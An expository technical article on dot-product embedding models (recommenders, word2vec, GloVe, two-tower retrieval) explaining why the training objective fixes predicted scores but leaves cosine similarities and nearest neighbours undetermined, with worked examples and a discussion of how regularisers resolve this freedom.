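# Why the similarity of learned embeddings is not fixed by the training objective

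## What does a dot-product model learn, and how are its embeddings compared?

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model learns for an input such as an item, a user or a word. Recommender systems, search engines and language models use embeddings because a computer can compare two vectors quickly, even when the things they represent, like two films, have no obvious common measure. In many of these models, the prediction depends on two embeddings only through their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

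Film recommendation is the standard example. A company knows how some customers rated some films and wants to predict the missing ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the approach that did best in the Netflix Prize, a public contest for which the film-rental company Netflix released more than 100 million ratings from about 500,000 customers. Every user u gets a vector $a_u$ and every film i a vector $b_i$ of the same length k, typically between 20 and 100. Each coordinate of a film's vector records how far the film has some learned trait, and the matching coordinate of a user's vector records how much the user likes that trait. The predicted rating is $a_u \cdot b_i$. With the user vectors as the rows of a matrix A and the film vectors as the rows of a matrix B, the table of all predicted scores is

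$$M = AB^T.$$

Suppose k = 2, with two users, Ann (1, 1) and Ben (2, −1), and three films, P (1, 1), Q (3, 3) and R (1, 0). Ann's scores for P, Q and R are 2, 6 and 1, and Ben's are 1, 3 and 2. These six scores are the entries of M and the model's only predictions.

Word models work the same way, with contexts in place of users and words in place of films. In word2vec, a widely used software package for learning word vectors, a word's contexts are the words within a few positions of it in the text. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, by Levy and Goldberg, analyses word2vec's best-known training method, skip-gram with negative sampling. The model converts the dot product of a word's vector and a context's vector into a probability that the pair came from real text. Training raises this probability for pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for words paired with randomly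 drawn contexts.

Levy and Goldberg showed that if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair separately, this procedure's optimal dot product for a word w and a context c is PMI(w, c) − log n, where n is the number of random contexts per real pair. PMI, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how many times more often the pair occurs than it would by chance. For a pair eight times as common as chance, with n = 5, the optimum is log(8/5), or about 0.47. So word2vec, which looks like a small neural network, also fits a table of scores with a product of two matrices.

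### Which models have this form

Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, uses the name "dot product models" for the recommenders in this class. His "context" can be a user, a user at a certain hour, or a sequence of earlier purchases. The main families, including those for words, are these:

| Family | Rows of A | Rows of B | What the scores fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | users | items | ratings, clicks or purchases |
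| Latent semantic analysis (LSA) | documents | words | counts of words in documents |
| word2vec (skip-gram with negative sampling) | context words | words | PMI minus a constant |
| GloVe | context words | words | logarithms of co-occurrence counts |
| Two-tower retrieval | outputs of a user network | outputs of an item network | which items users chose |

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fits the logarithm of a co-occurrence count with the dot product plus two learned numbers, called biases, one for the word and one for the context. Koren and colleagues add similar biases to account for users who rate harshly and films that most people like. Biases are separate from the vectors, so the prediction still depends on the vectors only through their dot product. *GloVe* also gives each pair's error a weight that increases with the co-occurrence count up to 100 and then stays constant,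 which keeps very frequent pairs from dominating the fit.

In two-tower retrieval, neural networks compute the vectors, which are no longer free parameters. One network, or tower, computes a user's vector from a history or profile, and another computes an item's vector from its title and description. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) stacks the towers' outputs into a user matrix and an item matrix and treats the final step as matrix factorisation, which again gives $M = AB^T$.

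Dot-product models are still used now that large language models are available. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) describes two-tower models as widely used for large-scale retrieval, and *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) uses a single language model as both towers and keeps the dot product as the score. These models are practical because an item's vector does not depend on the user, so a company can compute vectors for the whole catalogue in advance and search them quickly.

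### Comparing two embeddings

After training, people usually put the vectors to a second use and ask which items resemble each other. The commonest measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length. Euclidean distance, $\|x - y\|$, is the straight-line distance and takes length into account. An item's nearest neighbours are the items most similar to it under the chosen measure.

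In the small example, the nearest neighbour of film P is Q by cosine but R by distance. The embeddings of P and Q point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, while P and R have a cosine of 0.71. But Q is 2.83 away from P, and R is only 1 away.

Training and use also differ in which vectors they compare, and this is a larger gap than the choice of measure. Every term in the fitting error pairs one row of A with one row of B, such as a user with a film or a context with a word. No term contains the dot product of two films or the angle between them, yet a "similar items" shelf or a list of related words compares rows of B with each other. "Nearest-neighbour search" in two-tower retrieval does use the comparison the model learned to make, because it finds the items with the highest dot product with a user's vector.

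The two comparisons give visibly different results for words. *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking* (2016) keeps both sets of word2vec vectors and compares "yale" with the vectors in each. The vectors close to it in the same set belong to words of the same type, such as "harvard" and "nyu". Those close to it in the other set belong to words that occur with it, such as "faculty" and "alumni". The examples are anecdotal, but they show the difference clearly. The training data contain evidence about which words appear near "yale", and a reader infers its similarity to "harvard" from the resulting vectors.

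There is reason to expect the inference to work, because words that appear in the same contexts have to produce similar scores against those contexts, and so should end up with similar vectors. In the extreme case, if two items get identical scores from every user and the user vectors span all k dimensions, the items must have the same vector. But this argument does not establish how to rank items that are only somewhat alike, which a list of neighbours requires. Levy and Goldberg give the same intuition about shared contexts and add that they know of no formal proof that the training method gives similar words a high dot product. They also observe that people who use the word vectors to compute similarities typically ignore the context vectors.

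### Why people read distance as meaning

People compare embeddings by distance or angle mainly because the nearest neighbours so often look right. On Stanford NLP's GloVe page, the words closest to "frog" include "frogs", "toad", "lizard" and several scientific names, among them "litoria" and "eleutherodactylus", which few people would have thought of. The page recommends Euclidean distance or cosine similarity as an effective measure of how close two words are in meaning. It also gives the training objective, which is to make the dot product of word vectors equal the logarithm of the words' probability of co-occurrence. The dot product is a different quantity from both measures, and neither follows from the objective as stated. Researchers also use distance and angle to judge such models. Pennington and colleagues remark that the main test of a set of word vectors is usually the distance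 or angle between pairs of them.

Maps and clusters are persuasive in the same way. Koren and colleagues plotted films by the first two coordinates of a factorisation of the Netflix data. One axis ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, the other from mainstream, formulaic films to quirky independent ones, and a film-goer would recognise the groups in the plot. *Annie Hall* appeared beside *Citizen Kane*. Koren and colleagues explain that both are admired classics by famous directors, though very different in style, and then mention that the third coordinate separates them. Their explanation may well be right, but they gave it after seeing where the films fell, and someone who looked at the first three coordinates would not have needed it.

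Pennington and colleagues offer a principled link between GloVe and meaning. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio is 0.085 for "gas" and 1.36 for "water". Ratios far from 1 identify words that distinguish ice from steam. They build the model so that the dot product of the context vector for "solid" with the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" gives the logarithm of the ratio, about 2.2. This is a good argument for reading meaning into the vectors, but it concerns how a word, or the difference between two words, relates to a context, and doesn't involve the distance between "ice" and "steam".

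### The training objective and what leaves it unchanged

A training objective is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For the film model of Koren and colleagues it is

$$\sum_{(u,i)} \left[ (r_{ui} - a_u \cdot b_i)^2 + \lambda \left( \|a_u\|^2 + \|b_i\|^2 \right) \right],$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the rating that user u gave film i and the sum runs over the known ratings. The squared error measures the fit. The rest is the regulariser, a penalty on large vectors that discourages the model from fitting accidents of the data, and the constant λ sets its strength. Rendle describes other ways to measure fit. One treats each user-item pair as a yes-or-no question, another asks whether a chosen item outscores an unchosen one, and a third has the model pick the chosen item from the whole catalogue. Apart from the regulariser, all of them depend on the vectors only through the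 scores.

In the smallest case, there is one user, one film, a rating of 6 and k = 1, so the model has just two numbers, a and b, and the fitting error is $(6 - ab)^2$. The error is zero when a = 2 and b = 3, and also when a = 1 and b = 6. Multiplying a by any non-zero number and dividing b by the same number never changes the error. A change of the parameters that leaves the objective unchanged is a symmetry of the objective; some papers call this freedom a "gauge". The product ab is identifiable, meaning that the objective fixes it, but a and b are identifiable only up to this rescaling.

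A regulariser can remove this freedom. The penalty $a^2 + b^2$ is 37 for 1 and 6, but 13 for 2 and 3. Among all pairs that multiply to 6, it is smallest when the two numbers are equal, where it is 12. The penalty also changes the prediction. With λ = 1, the best choice is √5 for both numbers, or −√5 for both, and the product drops to 5.

For longer vectors, a matrix replaces the factor. GL(k) is the group of all invertible k-by-k matrices, meaning the linear maps that can be undone. One member of GL(2) doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second. It sends film P to (2, 1) and film R to (2, 0), which shrinks the angle between them from 45 to about 27 degrees. O(k) is the much smaller group of rotations and reflections, which preserve every length and angle. A quarter turn sends P to (−1, 1) and R to (0, 1), still 45 degrees apart. Cosine similarity therefore stays the same under every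 member of O(k) but changes under most other members of GL(k).

The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the freedom concrete. It writes any matrix X as $U \Sigma V^T$, where U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative "singular values" that measure how much each direction contributes. Suppose one viewer rates two films 2 and 1, and another rates them 1 and 2. The singular values are 3, for what the viewers have in common, and 1, for the contrast between them. Dropping the smaller one leaves a table with 1.5 in every cell, the closest approximation, in squared error, that one-dimensional vectors (k = 1) can give. LSA obtains its vectors this way.

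The SVD has three factors but a dot-product model needs two, so Σ has to be combined with one or both of the others. All of Σ can be multiplied into the word matrix, or its square root can be multiplied into both the word and context matrices. Both splits give exactly the same M, but Levy and Goldberg found that the even split worked much better on tasks about word meaning. They acknowledged that the theoretical reason was unclear.

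### The question

A dot-product model predicts scores from A and B together, but its item neighbours come from B alone. If the same scores can come from different matrices B, then something other than the predictions must determine which items count as similar. This could be the regulariser, the course of training, or a convention about where to put Σ. A list of neighbours may therefore partly reflect that factor rather than the data.

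Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that researchers train word vectors by minimising one function but judge them with another, usually based on cosine similarity, and that the training function has more symmetries than the one used for judging. One set of word vectors may therefore score higher than another on a similarity test largely because of which of the equally good solutions training happened to find.

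Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study recommender models to explain why cosine similarity sometimes works better in practice than the plain dot product and sometimes worse. For linear models that can be solved exactly, they show that the cosines between items can be arbitrary under one common regulariser and unique under another. They attribute the arbitrariness to the fact that the learned vectors can change without changing the model's dot products, rather than to cosine similarity itself.

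## How can identical predictions come with different nearest neighbours?

The freedom to rescale one user's number against one film's carries over to longer vectors. Take any invertible k-by-k matrix C, apply it to every item vector, and make the compensating change to the user vectors:

$$B \to BC^T, \qquad A \to AC^{-1}.$$

Each item vector $b_i$ becomes $Cb_i$. The table of predicted scores becomes

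$$(AC^{-1})(BC^T)^T = AC^{-1}CB^T = AB^T,$$

which is the table the model started with. C cancels because every score pairs a user vector with an item vector. A product of two item vectors contains nothing that could cancel it:

$$(Cb_i)\cdot(Cb_j) = b_i^T C^T C\, b_j = b_i^T G\, b_j, \qquad G = C^TC.$$

The metric matrix G is symmetric and positive-definite, which means that $x^TGx$ is positive for every non-zero x. It therefore defines lengths and angles of its own, and the cosine of items i and j after the change is

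$$\cos_G(b_i, b_j) = \frac{b_i^T G\, b_j}{\sqrt{b_i^T G\, b_i}\,\sqrt{b_j^T G\, b_j}}.$$

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) derives the same formula for a hidden layer of a neural network that feeds a linear layer. For two users, the matrix is $G^{-1}$ instead, so C shrinks the user vectors in the directions in which it stretches the item vectors.

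No other change preserves the scores if M has rank k, meaning that the user vectors and the item vectors each span k dimensions. Suppose A′ and B′ give the same table as A and B. The columns of B and the columns of B′ both span the row space of M, so B′ = BC^T for some matrix C, which is invertible because B′ also has rank k. Then A′CB^T = AB^T, and since B has full rank, A′ = AC^(-1). The scores therefore determine the item vectors only up to an invertible linear map, an element of GL(k). If the user vectors span fewer than k dimensions, the item vectors are even less constrained, because adding a vector perpendicular to all the user vectors to an item vector doesn't change its scores.

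According to Carrington and colleagues, applying any invertible map to an optimal matrix of word vectors in LSA, word2vec or GloVe gives another optimal matrix. This requires an objective that depends on A and B only through the product AB^T. The objective that Koren and colleagues use doesn't meet this condition because it penalizes each vector separately.

### Rotations and rescalings together

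Steck and colleagues discuss two special cases of C. A rotation turns the user and item vectors together. A diagonal rescaling multiplies each coordinate of the item vectors by its own factor and divides the same coordinate of the user vectors by that factor. These look like small parts of GL(k), but in combination they generate all of it. The singular value decomposition writes any invertible C as

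$$C = U\Sigma V^T,$$

where U and V are now square, and so belong to O(k), and every singular value is positive. Applying C means rotating by $V^T$, multiplying each coordinate by its singular value, and rotating again by U.

The last rotation changes no angle. The first changes none by itself either, but it can affect cosines because it determines which directions the rescaling then stretches. This is visible in the metric matrix G = VΣ²V^T, which contains V but not U.

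### Three items and two users

A model with k = 2 is enough to change a nearest neighbour. Suppose the items are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the users are (1, 0) and (0, 4). Multiplying the items' first coordinates by 1/2 and their second by 2, and the users' first coordinates by 2 and their second by 1/2, leaves every user-item dot product unchanged. But the first item's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity changes from (2, 1) to the item that was originally (1, 3).

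| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Item 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Item 3 | (1, 3) | (0.5, 6) |
| User 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| User 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| User 1's scores for items 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| User 2's scores for items 1, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 12 | 4, 4, 12 |
| Cosine of items 1 and 2 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Cosine of items 1 and 3 | 0.894 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of items 2 and 3 | 0.707 | 0.928 |

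In the original coordinates, items 1 and 2 have cosine 3/(√2 · √5) = 0.949 and items 1 and 3 have cosine 4/(√2 · √10) = 0.894, so item 2 is the nearest neighbour of item 1. After the rescaling, item 3 is the nearest neighbour. All six scores are unchanged, so testing the model's predictions cannot distinguish the two versions.

Item 1's nearest neighbour changes from item 2 to item 3 because the rescaling changes the angles between the vectors. The original vectors for items 2, 1 and 3 point 26.6, 45 and 71.6 degrees above the horizontal axis. The rescaling turns them towards the vertical, to 63.4, 76.0 and 85.2 degrees, and brings the steeper vectors closest together. The angle between items 1 and 3 shrinks from 26.6 to 9.3 degrees, while the angle between items 1 and 2 shrinks only from 18.4 to 12.5 degrees.

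The rescaling in the table stretches the second coordinate four times as much as the first, which is more than is needed to change item 1's nearest neighbour. If t is the ratio of the second factor to the first, the tangent of the angle between items 1 and 2 is t/(2 + t²), and for items 1 and 3 it is 2t/(1 + 3t²). The angles are equal at t = √3, about 1.73, and item 3 is nearer for every larger t.

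Rescaling can change which items are closest under Euclidean distance as well as under cosine similarity. In the original coordinates, item 1 is at distance 1 from item 2 and distance 2 from item 3. The rescaling in the table keeps that order, with distances 0.5 and 4. The opposite rescaling, by 2 and 1/2, reverses it, with distances 2 and 1.

The plain dot product of two items also changes. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a reply to Steck and colleagues, states the diagonal freedom correctly but illustrates it with the mistaken claim that multiplying the coordinates of two item vectors by d and 1/d preserves their inner product. With d = 1/2, the product of items 1 and 2 goes from 3 to 4.5. The product of an item and a user stays the same, because the user's vector is multiplied by the inverse factors. The mistake would matter to anyone who wanted to replace the cosine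 of two items with their dot product, because it implies that the dot product is fixed, when the scores don't determine it either.

### How arbitrary are the similarities?

Steck and colleagues call the cosines in such a model arbitrary, which is literally true for any two items whose vectors are not parallel. An invertible C can map the two vectors to any other non-parallel pair, so they can have any lengths and any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

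Items 1 and 2 from the example started only 18.4 degrees apart. The map

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), with cosine 0, so a person who reads cosine as resemblance would now call them unrelated. The same map sends item 3 to (5, −2), whose cosine with item 2 is −0.37. The compensating change takes the users to (1, 2) and (4, 4), and the scores are still 1, 2, 1 and 4, 4, 12.

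This version also changes the cosines between users and items. Steck and colleagues point out that these cosines depend on C only through the lengths of the vectors, because the dot product in the numerator is a score, which C does not change. User 2's cosines with the three items were originally 0.707, 0.447 and 0.949, so item 3 ranked first, in line with its score of 12. The cosines are now 0.707, 0.707 and 0.394, so a recommender that ranked by cosine would put item 3 last, although its score is three times that of either other item.

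The same argument extends to k items at once, as long as their vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a combination of the others. Put the k vectors into the rows of a square matrix S, and let P be any positive-definite table of inner products that someone would like them to have. The equation $SGS^T = P$ has exactly one solution,

$$G = S^{-1}P\,(S^{-1})^T,$$

and it is positive-definite, so some C produces it. With k = 100, a person could pick 100 films with independent vectors and make them all perpendicular to each other, or make any two of them near twins, without altering a single predicted rating. For fewer than k independent items the choice is just as free and leaves part of G undecided.

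Past k items, the freedom runs out. Carrington and colleagues count how much of it there is. GL(k) has k² dimensions, one for each entry of C. The rotations account for k(k − 1)/2 of them and change no cosine. Multiplying every vector by the same number accounts for one more and changes no cosine either. That leaves

$$k^2 - \frac{k(k-1)}{2} - 1 = \frac{k(k+1)}{2} - 1$$

free numbers that can affect the similarities. They are the entries of the symmetric matrix G, less one for its overall scale.

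Carrington and colleagues also prove that G is the right thing to count, because two maps $C_1$ and $C_2$ have the same G exactly when they differ by a rotation. If $C_1^TC_1 = C_2^TC_2$, then $C_1C_2^{-1}$ multiplied by its own transpose gives the identity, so it belongs to O(k). The QR decomposition also gives one representative for each G. It splits any C into an upper-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, applied first, and a rotation, applied second. Only the triangular matrix affects angles, and it has k(k + 1)/2 entries that need not be zero.

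They add that the cosine of two word vectors changes under C unless C is a rotation combined with a uniform scaling. This is slightly too strong for a single pair, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay perpendicular under every diagonal rescaling, but only such a C preserves the cosines of all pairs in the space. A map that preserves every cosine keeps every perpendicular pair perpendicular, so Gx must be a multiple of x for every vector x, which is true only if G is a multiple of the identity.

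For word vectors with 300 coordinates, the formula gives 45,149 free numbers. Carrington and colleagues point out that this is typically far more than the number of cases in a word-similarity test, so choosing C to raise the score on one test would probably overfit that test. It is common to raise the singular values to an adjustable power before multiplying them into the word matrix, but varying that power covers only a single curve in the set of possible choices of C.

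The freedom looks small, though, compared with the number of cosines. A catalogue of 10,000 films has 49,995,000 pairs, and with k = 100 only 5,049 numbers determine all their cosines, so the cosines can't all be chosen independently. This count agrees with the result for k independent items. 100 such films have 4,950 cosines and 100 lengths, which makes 5,050 numbers, or 5,049 without the overall scale. Fixing those numbers determines the positions of the remaining 9,900 films. Neighbour lists can still be unstable, because changing one entry of G can shift a large share of the cosines at once.

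The three-item example is small enough to work out completely. Its vectors satisfy

$$b_1 = 0.4\,b_2 + 0.2\,b_3,$$

and every C preserves this equation. Both weights are positive, so item 1 always points somewhere between items 2 and 3. The angle between items 2 and 3 is then always the sum of the other two angles, and item 1 is the nearest neighbour of item 2, and of item 3, in every version of the model. Only item 1's own neighbour is open. Its angles to items 2 and 3 can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 180 degrees, which uses both of the free numbers available at k = 2.

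### What a diagonal rescaling cannot do, and what no map can

A person who fixes the coordinates and only rescales them has much less room. The inner product of x and y becomes

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} d_l^2\, x_l\, y_l,$$

where $d_l$ is the factor for coordinate l. The weights $d_l^2$ are positive, so if x and y have only positive coordinates, every term is positive and the cosine cannot fall to zero or below. There are also only k − 1 free numbers, which is 99 instead of 5,049 when k = 100. In the example, diagonal rescalings can bring items 1 and 2 as close together as one likes but can never separate them by more than 19.5 degrees. For items 1 and 3 the limit is 30 degrees.

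Rotating the vectors before stretching them removes these limits. If a rotation places the horizontal axis between two vectors, their second coordinates have opposite signs, and stretching that coordinate increases the angle between them towards 180 degrees. Steck and colleagues rescale along the singular vectors of the data, which are fixed, so their examples cover only some of the changes that leave the scores the same. Negative cosines are still possible with their rescaling, because singular vectors usually have entries of both signs.

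Some relations survive every invertible map:

- Parallel vectors stay parallel. Films P (1, 1) and Q (3, 3) from the earlier example have cosine 1 in every version of their model, and Q's vector is always three times as long as P's.
- Linear relations such as the equation for $b_1$ above keep the same weights.
- Equal differences stay equal. If the vector for "king" minus that for "man" is exactly "queen" minus "woman", the equality holds after any C.

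Trained vectors rarely satisfy such relations exactly, and C can change the length of the error vector. C can also change the angle between perpendicular vectors, so whether two items have a cosine of 0 depends on the choice of C. The scores alone determine whether their cosine is 1.

### How far can a mild change move an angle?

The results so far allow C to be arbitrarily extreme. A milder C can change similarities much less. The condition number c measures how extreme C is, and equals the largest factor by which C stretches any vector divided by the smallest such factor. A rotation has c = 1, and the rescaling in the table has c = 4.

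Lin and Sinnamon (2012), in *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, prove an exact bound. If two vectors are at an angle φ before the map and ψ after it, then

$$\frac{1}{c}\tan\frac{\varphi}{2} \;\le\; \tan\frac{\psi}{2} \;\le\; c\,\tan\frac{\varphi}{2}.$$

At c = 2, two vectors 60 degrees apart can end up anywhere from about 32 to about 98 degrees apart, so a cosine of 0.5 can become anything from −0.14 to 0.85.

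The proof looks only at the plane that contains the two vectors x and y. Let n and N be the smallest and largest stretching factors of C in that plane, so that N/n is at most c. C multiplies every area in the plane by nN, and the parallelogram on x and y has area $\|x\|\|y\|\sin\varphi$, so

$$\|Cx\|\,\|Cy\|\,\sin\psi = nN\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\,\sin\varphi.$$

Lin and Sinnamon then show that

$$\|Cx\|\,\|Cy\|\,(1+\cos\psi) \;\ge\; n^2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\,(1+\cos\varphi).$$

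The tangent of half an angle is the sine of the full angle divided by one plus its cosine, so dividing the first line by the second gives the upper bound. Applying the upper bound to x and −y gives the lower bound.

The angle grows by the most the bound allows when C stretches least along the line midway between the two vectors and most along the difference of their unit vectors. Ordinary modelling conventions can produce this arrangement. In the earlier SVD example of two viewers and two films, with both singular values (3 and 1) kept, multiplying all of Σ into the film matrix gives the two films a cosine of 0.8, or an angle of 36.9 degrees. Splitting Σ evenly between the film and viewer matrices gives 0.5, or 60 degrees, and multiplying all of it into the viewer matrix gives 0, or 90 degrees. Each step is a map with c = √3 and multiplies the tangent of the half-angle by √3, the maximum.

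Lin and Sinnamon trace the inequality to Helmut Wielandt, who bounded how much a map can change the angle between perpendicular directions. Householder and Bauer (1960), in *Some inequalities involving the euclidean condition of a matrix*, extended his result to every starting angle. These earlier forms concern angles between lines, which are never more than 90 degrees, so they limit only the absolute value of the cosine. For the pair at 60 degrees with c = 2, they guarantee a new angle between 32 and 148 degrees. Lin and Sinnamon's version distinguishes a vector from its opposite, which lowers the upper limit to 98 degrees. Yan and Wu (2013), in *A Bauer-Hausdorff Matrix Inequality*, state the older inequality in terms of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the metric matrix. The ratio of these eigenvalues is c² rather than c, because G = C^TC squares every stretching factor.

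The bound also implies that changing the angle between items 1 and 2 of the example from 18.4 degrees to a right angle requires c of at least 6.2. The map used above has c = 6.9. More generally, Lin and Sinnamon show that no cosine can change by more than 2(c − 1)/(c + 1), which is about 0.67 at c = 2 and under 0.1 at c = 1.1. So if the versions of a model that someone might reasonably use differ only by maps with c close to 1, the cosines are nearly determined.

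Neighbour lists are more fragile than the cosines behind them, because a list depends on comparisons between cosines that may be almost equal. The bound guarantees that item j stays closer to item i than item l does when

$$\frac{\tan(\varphi_{il}/2)}{\tan(\varphi_{ij}/2)} > c^2.$$

For item 1 in the example, the ratio on the left is 1.45, so item 2 stays its nearest neighbour under every map with c below about 1.2. For two candidates with cosines of 0.80 and 0.79 to the same item, the ratio is only 1.03, and the guarantee ends at c = 1.014, when C stretches one direction 1.4 per cent more than another. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so many maps beyond that point would still keep the order. In a large catalogue, however, many candidates have cosines this close together, and Cain found in a small image classifier that neighbour lists became less stable as the condition number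 rose.

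## How does the regulariser decide which items look alike?

A map C that leaves every score unchanged can still change the training objective, because the regulariser may depend on more than the scores. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties that differ in whether such a map can change them. Their data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, where an entry might be 1 if the user watched that film. Each item has a weight vector, stored as a row of a matrix W, and a user's vector is the sum of the weight vectors for the items in their history. The user matrix is therefore A = XW. (Steck and colleagues write A for the weights, so their user embeddings are XA.) Training fits the scores $M = AB^T = XWB^T$ to X.

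Writing $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, the objective with a *product penalty* is

$$\|X - XWB^T\|^2 + \lambda\,\|WB^T\|^2,$$

and the objective with *separate penalties* is

$$\|X - XWB^T\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|XW\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right).$$

Under the product penalty, W and B appear only as the product $WB^T$, a table with a row and a column for each item, so all of GL(k) remains a symmetry. The separate penalties depend on the lengths of the user and item vectors. Most maps in GL(k) change these lengths, so only rotations remain symmetries.

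Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) prove the same contrast for a closely related pair of objectives in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. In their smallest case, W and B are single numbers w and b, and the data are one number x. With a product penalty, the best pairs form the curve $wb = 1/(1+\lambda/x^2)$. With separate penalties on w and b, and λ below $x^2$, only two pairs are best. Both have w = b, and they differ only in sign. They also trained larger models on artificial data, and W and B converged to each other only under the separate penalties.

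### The two solutions

Both objectives have exact solutions in terms of the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^T$. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly one pattern of consumption occurs in the data, and the matching column of $V$ gives each item's weight in that pattern. $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain only the columns for the $k$ strongest patterns.

With the product penalty, the solution is

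$$WB^T = V_k\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda/\sigma_i^2}\right)V_k^T.$$

Multiplying a user's history by $V_k$ measures how much of each pattern the history contains. The diagonal matrix shrinks each amount, multiplying it by a factor close to 1 for strong patterns and close to 0 for weak ones. $V_k^T$ then turns the results back into scores for items. The formula fixes the product but not how the factors are divided between W and B. Steck and colleagues put the square root of each factor into both and point out that this is only a convention.

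With separate penalties, the solution gives both matrices:

$$A = U_k\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\sqrt{(\sigma_i-\lambda)_+}\right), \qquad B = V_k\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\sqrt{(\sigma_i-\lambda)_+}\right).$$

Here $(y)_+$ is y when y is positive and 0 otherwise. Each singular value of the scores is λ smaller than the corresponding one in the data, and patterns with a singular value of λ or less disappear. The same diagonal matrix appears in A and B because the penalty applies equally to both. Rotating A and B together gives another solution, but rescaling them does not.

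The two penalties also shrink the data differently. With the strengths that Steck and colleagues use in their simulation, the singular values of the scores are:

| Singular value in the data | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product penalty, λ = 10,000 | 990 | 160 | 50 | 10 |
| Separate penalties, λ = 100 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

### Two extreme versions of one model

Steck and colleagues show what the product penalty permits by setting k = p, so that the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items. V is then a square matrix with $VV^T = I$. Suppose all the shrinking factors go into W, which leaves B = V. The table of dot products between items is

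$$BB^T = VV^T = I,$$

so any two different items have a cosine of exactly zero. Steck and colleagues call this result bizarre, since every item is similar to itself and to nothing else. The cosines between users and items are nevertheless perfectly usable in this version. All item vectors have length 1, so ranking the items for a given user by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by predicted score.

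The inverse rescaling puts all the factors into B and leaves W = V. The user vectors are then the rows of XV, and their dot products are $XVV^TX^T = XX^T$, so the cosines between users are the same as in the raw data. For example, someone who has only watched *The Godfather* and someone who has only watched its sequel have a cosine of zero, even if many other people watched both. Items now generally have non-zero cosines with each other. They also have different lengths, so ranking them by their cosine with a user can give a different order from ranking them by score.

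The earlier table of two viewers and two films has singular values 3 and 1, so with λ = 1 the shrinking factors are 0.9 and 0.5. The model then predicts 1.6 and 1.1 in place of the first viewer's ratings of 2 and 1. These predictions are the same however the factors are divided between W and B, but the cosine between the films is 0 if the factors go into W, 0.29 if they are split evenly, and 0.53 if they go into B.

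Every pair of items can have a cosine of zero only when k = p, because a space cannot hold more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. This is a limiting case, since recommenders usually have far fewer dimensions than items. With a smaller k, choosing B = $V_k$ makes some cosines nonzero, but the training objective does not determine them either.

### Why people use the product penalty

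The product penalty would matter less if nobody trained with it, but it arises from a standard technique. In denoising, a model receives a damaged copy of its input and learns to reproduce the original. Dropout on the input is one way to do the damage. Suppose training deletes each entry of a user's history with probability q, and divides the surviving entries by 1 − q to keep the average unchanged. If the entries of X are 0 or 1, the expected error equals the error on the intact data plus

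$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j n_j\,\|s_j\|^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the row of $WB^T$ for item j and $n_j$ is the number of users who consumed that item. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models*, list this popularity-weighted penalty as the one that a denoising linear model effectively uses. The unweighted penalty corresponds to a different kind of damage. Kunin and colleagues derive it from adding independent noise of equal variance to every entry. Steck and colleagues don't separate the two cases, and for the symmetry it makes no difference, because both penalties depend only on $WB^T$.

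Steck and colleagues also cite experiments in which the product penalty predicted held-out data better than separate penalties. Li and colleagues report similar results on three public data sets. They use nDCG@100, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items a user later chose appear near the top of the first 100 recommendations.

| Low-rank model | MovieLens 20M | Netflix | Million Song |
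|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties | 0.392 | 0.365 | 0.279 |
| Product penalty, one strength per pattern | 0.408 | 0.380 | 0.301 |
| Product penalty from dropout | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.363 |

The middle row does not quite test Steck and colleagues' objective, because a separate strength for each pattern gives the model more settings to tune. The dissertation *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) suggests that models of this type have the advantage because they can use more of the patterns in the data. This fits the shrinkage table above, where the separate penalties remove two patterns that the product penalty only weakens.

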